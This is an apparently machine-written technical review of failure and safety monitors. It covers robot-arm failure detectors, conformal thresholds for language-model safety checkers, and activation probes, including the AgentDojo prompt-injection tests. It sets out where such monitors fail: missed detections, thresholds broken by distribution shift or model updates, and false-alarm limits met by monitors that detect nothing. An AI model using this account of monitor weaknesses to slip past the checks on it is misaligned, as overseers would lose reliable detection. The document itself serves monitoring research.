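| Share of runs that fail | Cost of a reset | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 10 typical successful runs | 1.0% |
| 50% | 10 typical successful runs | 3.5% |
| 14% | 1 typical successful run | 6.3% |
| 50% | 1 typical successful run | 17% |
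| 14% | Nothing | 15% |

When a robot fails more often, a monitor has more chances to save time and fewer healthy runs to interrupt. The gain is limited, because a wrongly stopped run has to start again on a robot that often fails. Faster resets help more. With 14% of runs failing, the example monitor would start to save time overall once a reset took less than about 76 steps, roughly three quarters of the length of a typical successful run.

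The simulations also show that a monitor's usefulness depends on how often the robot fails. On the most weakened robot, which failed on 58% of its runs, an ideal detector would have been worth using with a false-alarm rate of up to about 10%. The gripper monitor's rate there was 9.7%, but using it was still worse than never intervening because it missed some failures and detected others late. Another monitor, based on an earlier method called SAFE, uses the model's internal activity. It did better than never intervening in three of six tests on weakened robots, and it saved the most, 0.04 resets per task, on the robot that failed 34% of the time.

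For software agents, a restart often uses little more than computing time. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a system that restarts unpromising runs of language-model agents. The system cut the amount of text the agents processed by 14.6% to 20.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which would have been far too high for the robot arms.

But interruptions can also reduce software agents' performance. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reports that stepping in partway through a task can disrupt reasoning that was going well. In its tests, even perfect failure prediction would have raised success rates by at most 4 to 8 percentage points.

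### Monitors that score well but cost more than they save

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also checked whether these monitors would have failed on the usual metrics. They tested 15 combinations of a monitor and a set of test runs on five measures of detection or timing. A combination passed a measure if it scored better than a reference value by more than chance could explain. The combinations passed 61 of the 75 tests. But none of the 15 passed when the team tested whether acting on the alarms cost less than never intervening.

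The contrast arises partly because beating chance at ranking failures is much easier than beating a policy of leaving the robot alone, which works well when 86% of runs succeed. The 75 verdicts also overlap heavily, so they are not 75 separate pieces of evidence. Even so, a team that chose a monitor by these measures could easily deploy one that made its robots slower.

Some of the high scores came from differences in run length. Every failed run lasted exactly 220 steps and successful ones were shorter, so counting steps alone separated them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The gripper monitor's AUROC was 0.979 over whole runs but only 0.637 over the early part of each run. A timer that stopped every run at step 168 had almost the same cost as never intervening, so it was a better choice than the gripper monitor.

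Measures that reward early alarms did not fix the problem. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) introduced one because detectors that catch similar numbers of failures can catch them at quite different times. All 15 combinations passed under that measure.

Responding to an alarm with the scripted recovery instead of a restart helped more, cutting the extra cost to between a third and a thirteenth of what it had been. But on the two LIBERO-Plus robots, no monitor did clearly better than never intervening. When thresholds were chosen to minimise cost, the best one in five of eight cases was so high that the monitor never raised an alarm on the test runs.

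Predicting whether intervening would help may work better than predicting whether the run will fail. Zhang, Wan and colleagues tested this in *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) by replaying language-model agents' runs and trying different actions from the same point. On ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, training the signal on the benefit of intervening reduced its regret, the shortfall from the best available decision, from 0.51 to 0.09. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks, where intervening mattered less.

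*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a paper on coding agents, adds that such comparisons should give both sides the same number of attempts. Otherwise, a monitor that triggers a retry can look useful only because the agent got a second chance.

### What the simulation leaves out

All of these results come from a simulator, and the cost of a reset is assumed. The team varied that cost, and the gripper monitor still lost money when a reset cost only as much as two typical successful runs. The team also tested only one recovery script. *CheckVLA* (2026) describes a more flexible response, which rewrites the rest of the arm's planned movements after an alarm. This could move the horizon later.

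The biggest gap is that every failure was a time-out. Nothing broke, so stopping a failing run could save only time. *Physical AI* points out that a real failure may damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its plan.

Counting damage from failures can reverse the result. Suppose one failure in ten would break something worth 10 resets, and that any alarm came early enough to prevent it. The break-even rate for the example monitor would rise from 1% to about 11%, so its actual rate of 7.25% would be acceptable. However, that monitor's alarms came at step 133 on average, by which time the arm may have dropped something. When failure is harmless, the low break-even rates are a reason not to restart a robot at every sign of trouble, but they do not apply to a robot carrying glass or working next to a person.

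### Alarm times relative to the start of failure

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when alarms come relative to the start of the failure. Developers usually know only whether a run succeeded, so SAFE labels every step of a failed run as failing, including the many before anything went wrong. Park and colleagues train their monitor to score the most suspicious step of a failed run higher than the most suspicious step of a successful one. They also train it to give higher scores after the sharpest jump than before it.

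On simulated tasks with two models, OpenVLA and π0, the new monitor's alarms came before the failure began, by 1.9% to 7.8% of the length of the run on average. One version of SAFE was late in three of the four settings, by 27.2% of the run in the worst case. In a 60-second run, the new monitor would be about 1 to 5 seconds early, and SAFE would be about 16 seconds late in its worst case. The new monitor's balanced accuracy was also higher, at 83% to 89%.

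These averages cover only the failures that the monitor detected, and early and late alarms can cancel out. If a monitor raises an alarm for no good reason and the run happens to fail later, the score also counts the alarm as a correct early warning. This matters because the team set thresholds that allow false alarms on 15% to 25% of successful runs, far too many for the robots in *RESCUE* to restart at every alarm.

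GPT-5.2 judged when each failure began by watching the complete video and marking the first irreversible mistake or the point where the robot's behaviour became clearly unrecoverable. Four researchers reviewed 76 of the videos and agreed with 90.7% of the marks, but they saw the model's mark before giving their opinion, which probably made agreement more likely. A mistake that is visible on video may also come after the recoverability horizon, as the dropped objects did, so an alarm just before the visible mistake could still be too late for some responses.

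The monitor is fast enough, taking about a millisecond per step. A vision-language model that the team tried as a judge took 2.3 seconds and was less accurate.

### Updating a threshold after deployment

A threshold that worked in testing can become wrong when the lighting changes, the gripper wears or the robot gets a new task. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) lets the monitor keep learning from the outcome of each run.

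Their threshold changes only after successful runs, because an alarm can be false only if the run would have succeeded. With a target false-alarm rate of α and a step size of η, the rule is

new threshold = old threshold + η × (*a* − α)

where *a* is 1 if the successful run had an alarm and 0 if it did not. The team used a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, with scores between 0 and 1. A false alarm therefore raises the threshold by 0.045, and a successful run without one lowers it by 0.005. The threshold stays level on average when one successful run in ten has an alarm.

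With these settings, the rule keeps the false-alarm rate within 21 divided by the number of successful runs so far of its target. After 1,000 successes, the rate can be off by at most about 2 percentage points, but after 100 it can be off by 21, which is too loose a limit to be useful. The limit also applies to the rate over the whole history, so a long period with few false alarms can hide a recent burst of them.

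In simulation, the overall false-alarm rate was 8.2% to 8.9%, but it rose to between 19% and 37% when the lighting and the objects changed at once. Updating the threshold after every run, including failures, worked badly. The rule kept raising the threshold to hold alarms to 10% of all runs, even when many more than 10% were failing. On one set of tasks, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but the monitor detected only 29% of the failures instead of 94%.

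Moving the threshold cannot help if the signal no longer separates failing runs from healthy ones. On 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, a fixed monitor had an AUROC of 0.536, barely better than guessing, after the robot switched to another task or a new version of its model. Jadhav and colleagues therefore also refit the last layer of the monitor's network after each run, which raised the AUROC to a still modest 0.656. While the task stayed the same, the updated monitor did slightly worse than the fixed one. The tests on real robots provide no evidence about false alarms, because the team had only five runs for setting each threshold.

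An operator could use the break-even formula to choose the target. But if the formula gives 1%, the operator needs 2,100 successful runs before the limit guarantees a rate below even 2%.

### Why a rescued run is not a false alarm

In these tests the alarms never stopped the robot, so the team saw how each run ended without intervention. In real use, the log would record a run rescued after an alarm as a success with an alarm, and the update rule would count that alarm as false. The orchard robot's team might make the same mistake with a well-timed valve closure.

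Suppose 20 of 100 runs would fail without intervention. The monitor raises an alarm on 18 of them, and the recovery saves 12. It also raises false alarms on 8 of the 80 healthy runs, which all succeed anyway. The false-alarm rate is therefore 8 in 80, which meets the 10% target. But the log records 92 successes, 20 of them with alarms, so counting every alarm on a successful run as false gives a rate of 22%.

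The update rule would raise the threshold 20 times by 0.045 and lower it 72 times by 0.005, a net rise of 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1 if the alarms stayed the same. In practice, the rising threshold would silence many of them, including the ones that had been saving runs. The monitor would more quickly lose its ability to trigger recovery if recovery worked better.

Leaving out every run with an alarm causes the opposite problem. Only successful runs without an alarm would remain, each would lower the threshold, and the monitor would eventually raise alarms all the time.

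Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues avoid the problem by counting an alarm as false only if the run would have succeeded without it, which they know from the original run. An operator who stops a real robot can't see how that run would have ended, but can let a random half of the runs with alarms continue and count each of those twice, to stand in for the ones that were stopped. Jadhav and colleagues simulated this kind of sampling and found that it barely affected how well the monitor ranked failures, but they did not report its effect on the threshold.

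Letting runs continue is acceptable only if a failure would do little harm. Otherwise, the operator has to label the runs from video.

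## Language models and the proof that a threshold keeps its false-alarm rate

The self-updating threshold for the robot arms needs many successful runs before its guarantee is very useful. The alternative is to collect cases with known outcomes, called a *calibration set*, before release and use them to choose a threshold whose guarantee holds from the first day.

Two papers tested this on language models, with different results. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) kept false alarms within the chosen limit on mathematics problems and harmful conversations. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) found that one monitor with an excellent ranking score detected nothing, and that others raised about twice as many false alarms as intended.

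### From a score at each step to an alarm

A language model produces its output in steps, which can be tokens, lines of reasoning or whole replies, depending on the task. In the experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, a second model, the checker, estimates after each step the probability that the output so far is correct or harmless. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold. The software can then stop the output, run a stronger checker or call a person.

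If the threshold is 0.5 and the scores for a four-step answer are 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.85, the alarm comes at the third step, and the higher score at the fourth does not cancel it. An answer therefore triggers an alarm exactly when its lowest score is below the threshold, so the team can count false alarms per answer, however many steps the answer has.

### Choosing the threshold with conformal risk control

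The threshold comes from *conformal risk control*, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). To limit false alarms, the engineer takes *n* calibration answers that are known to be safe. For each possible threshold, *R* is the share of these answers that would trigger an alarm. The engineer then picks the highest threshold that satisfies

*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R* + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ ε

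where ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. If *k* of the *n* answers would trigger an alarm, this is the same as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ ε. The highest such threshold is the best choice because it catches the most failures.

Suppose the limit is 10% and the engineer has 19 correct answers. Their seven lowest scores are 0.12, 0.31, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.58 and 0.61, and the other twelve are above 0.65.

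1. The rule requires (*k* + 1)/20 ≤ 0.10, so at most one of the 19 answers may trigger an alarm.
2. A threshold of 0.31 flags only the answer that fell to 0.12.
3. Any higher threshold would also flag the answer that fell to 0.31, so the engineer chooses 0.31.

The added 1 in the rule stands for the next answer, which the engineer hasn't seen yet. If that answer is correct and comes from the same source as the other 19, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. It triggers a false alarm only if it ranks lowest or second lowest, which has a probability of 2 in 20, or 10%.

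This argument requires the calibration answers and the new one to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order of them is equally likely. The scores need not be accurate or follow any particular distribution. The error being controlled must also move in only one direction as the threshold rises. The number of false alarms meets this condition because raising the threshold never reduces it. The combined loss from false alarms and missed failures usually falls and then rises, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the method can fail badly for such quantities.

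### Control on average and control with high probability

The 10% in the example is an average over all the sets of 19 answers that the engineer might have drawn. The engineer has only one set, and the threshold chosen from it may have a higher false-alarm rate. If the 19 answers are independent, there is about a 42% chance that the true rate is above 10%, and about an 8% chance that it is above 20%.

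The error rate varies less when the threshold is chosen using a larger set of examples. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 medical images to choose a threshold for outlining growths in the gut, with a 10% limit on the share of each growth that the outline misses. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the missed share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter method, which controls the false-alarm rate with high probability. For each threshold, it calculates an upper limit on the true false-alarm rate that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, and then it picks the highest threshold whose upper limit is acceptable. At 95% confidence, at most 5% of calibration sets would lead to a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is too high. The method sets a lower threshold, which misses more failures, and it usually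 needs a larger calibration set.

Controlling the false-alarm rate on average may suit a company that sets thresholds for hundreds of similar monitors, because high rates on some are offset by low rates on others. A hospital or carmaker with a single monitor has more reason to want the stricter guarantee.

### Results on mathematics and harmful content

For mathematics, the team monitored two models on a standard set of problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% and Mistral-7B, a small older model, solved 26%. The checker was a model trained to judge individual steps of mathematical reasoning. Another model, o3-mini, compared the final answers with the official solutions, so any guarantee applies to the answers o3-mini marked correct.

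Both methods of setting a fixed threshold kept false alarms within the limits tested. As expected, controlling the false-alarm rate on average detected more wrong answers than controlling it with high probability. When either monitor caught a wrong answer, it did so about halfway through on average. Stopping there saves the computation needed to write the rest and keeps the user from reading it.

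The team compared these monitors with a more complex method called e-valuator, which gathers evidence over all the steps so far. E-valuator tended to catch more wrong answers, but much later. One of its two versions also exceeded the false-alarm limit on Mistral's answers when the limit was 5% or 10%.

The delay figures cover only the wrong answers that each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches only obvious early mistakes will look fast. This somewhat favours the simple thresholds. Counting each missed failure as an alarm at the end, as some robotics researchers do, would make the comparison fairer.

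On harmful content, the false-alarm rate stayed within its limit on both datasets, but the detection rate differed widely. One dataset contained single exchanges, and the team detected nearly all the harmful outputs using a checker that its developers had trained on similar data to recognise harm token by token. The other contained conversations in which people had tried over several turns to provoke a model into harmful replies. For these the team used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, and the detection rate stayed below 80%. Calibration worked equally well in both cases, so the difference came from the quality of the signal.

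A single threshold also doesn't vary with the position of each step. If a checker tends to give lower scores early on, when it has little to read, the early steps will produce most of the false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each step as a possible improvement.

### A model's own confidence as a signal

Running a checker beside the model takes a lot of compute, since the checker has to process every step. The model already calculates a probability for each token it writes, so the team tried using those probabilities instead. They scored each step of Mistral's mathematics by the probability of its least likely token, reasoning that an unusual token might indicate a mistake.

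With the false-alarm limit near 30%, the monitors using token probabilities detected about half of the wrong answers, while those using the external checker detected over 90%. Flagging 30% of all answers at random would detect 30% of the wrong ones, so the token probabilities carry some information, but not much. A low probability can mean there were several good ways to continue, and a model can assign high probability to a false statement.

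Even the external checker needed a false-alarm limit that would be far too loose for many uses. The limit works tolerably for Mistral because most of Mistral's answers are wrong, so 100 answers would produce about 67 true alarms and 8 false ones. If the checker detected 90% of Claude's errors at the same limit, 100 answers would produce 9 true alarms and 27 false ones.

Another option is to ask the model how confident it is. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, did this with agents built on 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent rated its own confidence after finishing a task. The team looked at two properties of these ratings:

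- *Calibration* is the match between confidence and success. When an agent reports 80% confidence, it should succeed about 80% of the time.
- *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures.

An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for alarms because they are the same for every task. A threshold is useful only if the ratings discriminate, meaning they tend to be lower on tasks the agent fails.

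Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on a simulated customer-service benchmark, but not noticeably on GAIA, a set of research tasks that require browsing and handling files, and in some of the newest models it got worse. The customer-service result rests on only 26 tasks, because the team left out 24 with errors, such as wrong answer keys, that had made agents look overconfident when they were right. Ratings given after a task cannot prevent anything the agent did during it, although they can still stop a bad result from being used.

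### Activation probes and false alarms per task

A language model's activations are a third source of signals, besides its text and its stated confidence. They are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. An *activation probe* is a small classifier, often little more than a weighted sum, trained to predict something from these numbers, such as whether a request is dangerous. OpenAI's first layer of monitoring uses internal activity in a similar way.

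Probes take little compute. In Gao's measurements, copying the activations out of a 7-billion-parameter model added no detectable delay for one request at a time and 0.067% for eight at once, not counting the probe's own calculation. However, the model calculates its activations from the text, so they contain no information that is absent from the text, and a good enough reader of the same text could in principle make the same prediction.

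Gao is mainly concerned with probes that get several chances to raise an alarm during one task. If each of ten steps has a 5% false-alarm rate and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a healthy task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%.

| Steps per task | Tasks with a false alarm, at 5% per step | Rate per step needed for 5% per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 1.0% |
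| 10 | 40.1% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 0.3% |

If the steps are not independent, the rate for ten steps can range from 5%, when they always raise alarms together, to 50%, when no two ever do. The rate per step alone therefore does not determine how often a person will be interrupted. The remedy is to set the threshold using the most suspicious score from each calibration task, as Schirmer and colleagues do for whole answers.

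### Why a 5% limit needs 59 healthy cases

Gao wants 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate stays within its limit, which sets a minimum size for the calibration set. In his tests a high score is suspicious, so the alarm sounds when a score exceeds the threshold. The most cautious threshold the data can support is the highest score among the healthy calibration cases.

That threshold is too low if more than 5% of future healthy cases would exceed it. This can happen only if every calibration case scored below the top 5% of healthy scores. Each case does so with a probability of 0.95, so *n* independent cases all do so with a probability of 0.95ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 0.05:

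0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The minimum is therefore 59. The same calculation gives 29 healthy cases for a 10% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. The 1% limit is roughly the break-even false-alarm rate for the robot arm that restarts at every alarm. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives the general formula, log δ / log(1 − α), for a limit of α and a confidence of 1 − δ. With fewer cases, an engineer has to accept a looser limit or less confidence.

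The minimum of 59 cases is enough to set a threshold, but a single healthy case with an extreme score can then determine the threshold for all later cases. Larger sets let the engineer ignore a few such cases. The next table shows how many healthy calibration cases may trigger an alarm when the limit is 10%.

| Healthy calibration cases | Control on average | Control with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
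| 19 | 1 | No threshold possible |
| 29 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 9 | 4 |
| 372 | 36 | 27 |

### A probe that ranked cases well but detected none

Gao tested the probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools such as email and messaging while an attacker hides instructions in the text that a tool returns. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The probes read the model's activations just after it received the hidden instructions and predicted whether the agent would follow them.

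The agent attempted each case ten times. Of the 82 cases in the results, 75 had at least one safe attempt, 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 had both. A case counts as a false alarm if any safe attempt triggers an alarm, and as detected if any unsafe attempt triggers one.

One probe, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 for telling unsafe attempts from safe ones. But it detected none of the 38 unsafe attempts at its 5% setting and only four at its 10% setting.

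Just two healthy cases can cause this. With 100 healthy calibration cases, Gao's rule for a 5% limit sets the threshold at the second-highest healthy score. Suppose two healthy cases score above every unsafe case, and every unsafe case scores above the other 98. The AUROC is then 0.98, but no unsafe case exceeds the threshold. The 0.922 was also calculated by treating each attempt separately, whereas the alarm rule uses the highest of up to ten scores, which makes a healthy case more likely to score high.

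Other monitors in the same test erred in the opposite direction, raising false alarms on 18.7% to 20.0% of the cases with safe attempts at their 10% settings. The 18.7% rate came from the probe that reads only the last token's activations. Gao calculates that this probe would have had about a 0.2% chance of raising so many false alarms if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution. The test cases involved different user tasks and probably differed from the calibration cases in some way that affected the false-alarm rate.

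Gao attaches several caveats to these results. The test had 38 unsafe cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 he had set in advance, so he labels it as having insufficient support. Detecting none of 38 is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. The averaging probe was a secondary analysis, and the main one detected two of the 38 cases. All the probes read one layer of one model under one type of attack. Ten attempts per case is a stress test. In a looser analysis with one attempt per case, a text-only monitor detected 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% setting, compared with 2 of 38 with ten attempts.

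### Where the probes helped

Gao ran two other tests in which probes clearly improved detection. In one, monitors had to recognise high-stakes requests, for example in medicine. In the other, they had to predict, before a model had written anything, whether it would refuse a request. The table compares text-only monitors with monitors that combine the text and a probe, and also includes the AgentDojo results.

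| Test | Monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% setting | Detected, 5% setting | False alarms, 10% setting | Detected, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | Text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 38% | 5.0% | 67% |
| High-stakes requests | Text and probe | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusals | Text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61% | 11.8% | 74% |
| Refusals | Text and probe | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
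| AgentDojo | Text | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5% | 20.0% | 58% |
| AgentDojo | Text and last-token probe | 0.799 | 0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |
| AgentDojo | Averaging probe | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |

At the 5% setting, the probe raised detection by 26 percentage points for high-stakes requests and 11 for refusals. The first gain is partly due to a weak baseline, since the text monitor in that test used only simple features of the wording. The 11-point gain is more impressive because the text monitor in the refusal test also had the predictions of a larger language model.

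None of these monitors reached Gao's requirement of 80% detection at both settings. The small calibration set may partly explain the shortfall on high-stakes requests. It had only 69 healthy cases, so the 5% threshold had to be set at the highest healthy score, and the actual false-alarm rate was below 1%. More calibration data might have justified a lower threshold and so raised the detection rate.

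Training a probe for the false-alarm rates that matter can also help. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained one for rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it detected 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at 5% failed, reducing detection from 72% to 57%.

### Limiting missed alarms instead

A false-alarm guarantee does not limit how many failures a monitor misses. A monitor that never raises an alarm meets any such guarantee, and the averaging probe almost never raised an alarm.

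Conformal risk control can limit missed alarms instead. The engineer uses calibration cases that are known to be failures and lets *R* be the share of them that trigger no alarm. The engineer then chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies the same inequality, because it raises the fewest false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues know of no earlier monitoring tool for language models that guarantees a missed-alarm rate.

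Suppose the engineer in the earlier example also has 19 wrong answers and wants to miss at most 10% of wrong answers. The rule allows one miss among the 19. If the two wrong answers that looked best had lowest scores of 0.70 and 0.62, the threshold must be just above 0.62 to catch the second. It would then flag seven of the 19 correct answers, or 37%.

The 10% limit on false alarms requires a threshold of at most 0.31, and the 10% limit on missed alarms requires one above 0.62. No threshold satisfies both, so the engineer has to loosen one of the limits or find a better signal.

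In the mathematics experiment, the missed-alarm rate stayed within its limits, but strict limits led to many false alarms, especially for Claude, which had more than Mistral. Schirmer and colleagues link this difference to Claude's larger share of correct answers, but that cannot fully explain it, because the false-alarm rate is measured only among correct answers, however many there are. Claude also produces fewer wrong answers to calibrate with, which requires a more cautious threshold, and a stronger model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

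Collecting failures is the other difficulty. If 1% of tasks fail, an engineer needs about 60 tasks to find 59 healthy ones, but about 5,900 to find 59 failures. Someone must also label them correctly. Creating failures artificially is faster, but the guarantee then covers artificial failures, which may be easier to detect than real ones.

### What breaks the guarantee

A change in what users send can raise the false-alarm rate even if the model and the monitor stay the same. Suppose a monitor raises false alarms on 2% of short healthy requests and 18% of long ones. If the calibration set contains equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 10%. If users later send 90% long requests, the rate rises to 16.4%.

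An engineer who knows the new mix of requests can correct for it by giving long requests more weight in the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this restores the guarantee, provided that the relation between a request and its right label has not changed. For unknown changes, they prove only a weak limit on how much the false-alarm rate can rise. This limit adds up a difference for every calibration case, so with 100 cases, a difference of 0.1% in each adds 10 percentage points to the guaranteed rate.

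A guarantee that holds overall can also fail for some groups of users. At the 5% setting in AgentDojo, the text monitor raised false alarms on 2.7% of all cases with safe attempts but on 14.3% of those involving the messaging service Slack.

A probe depends on the internal workings of one model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, updated the models in 12 ways and tested the old probes again. Compressing the models by storing their numbers less precisely lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of the tests. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new examples, lowered it by that much in 43% to 54%.

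The damage depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all updates, such a drop occurred in 57% of the tests with probes for private information and 8% of those with probes for refusals. At a 5% false-alarm rate, detection fell by a median of 14 percentage points for private information and 2 for refusals. A deployed monitor would keep its old threshold, so its false-alarm rate could change as well.

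New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information the probes needed was usually still there. Another repair, which needs no labels, runs the old and new models on the same prompts, learns to convert the new activations into the old form, and feeds the result to the old probe. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, though a case counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or reached 0.70. The repair restores the probe's ranking, but the engineer still needs healthy cases from the updated model to validate the threshold.

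The minimum of 59 applies only when the cases are independent. Suppose an engineer collects 60 healthy runs by repeating six tasks ten times each. If all the runs of a task get the same score, the set contains only six independent cases. The chance that the threshold allows more than 5% false alarms is then 0.95⁶, or 74%, instead of under 5%.

Gao ran into this problem in one of his tests. On ST-WebAgentBench, where agents work in a web browser, his calibration set contained only 23 independent healthy tasks, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit, so his software did not set a threshold. Without a threshold, the monitor could not raise any alarms, which is why it raised no false ones.

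Overlap between datasets causes a related problem. In the refusal test, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data, including 52 in the part that Gao used to set the threshold. He repeated the analysis on the other 762 requests. The detection rate at the 5% setting was 71% with the probe and 62% without it, so the overlap did not explain the probe's advantage.

Steps within a single run depend on one another too. Calibrating on whole runs avoids the problem, but it gives no warning when the assumptions behind the calibration stop being true. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that can detect this if there is an explicit model of how the environment should behave. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each observation at odds that yield no profit on average if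 the model is right. It raises an alarm when it has 1/α units. If the model is right, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most α, however long the run is and however much each step depends on earlier ones.

In their example, a robot on a line of cells should move as intended 65% to 85% of the time. A bet multiplies the money by 1.1 when a move to the right succeeds and by 0.4 when it fails. Even at an 85% success rate, the bet multiplies the money by 0.995 on average, a slight loss. But a wind that the model leaves out raises the success rate of moves to the right to 95%. The money then grows by about 4.6% per move in the long run, and reaches the 20 units needed for an alarm at a 5% limit after about 67 moves to the right.

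A language-model service rarely has such a model of its users. The e-valuator method uses the same betting principle but must estimate the odds from calibration data. Errors in those estimates are a likely reason one version exceeded its false-alarm limit on Mistral's answers.
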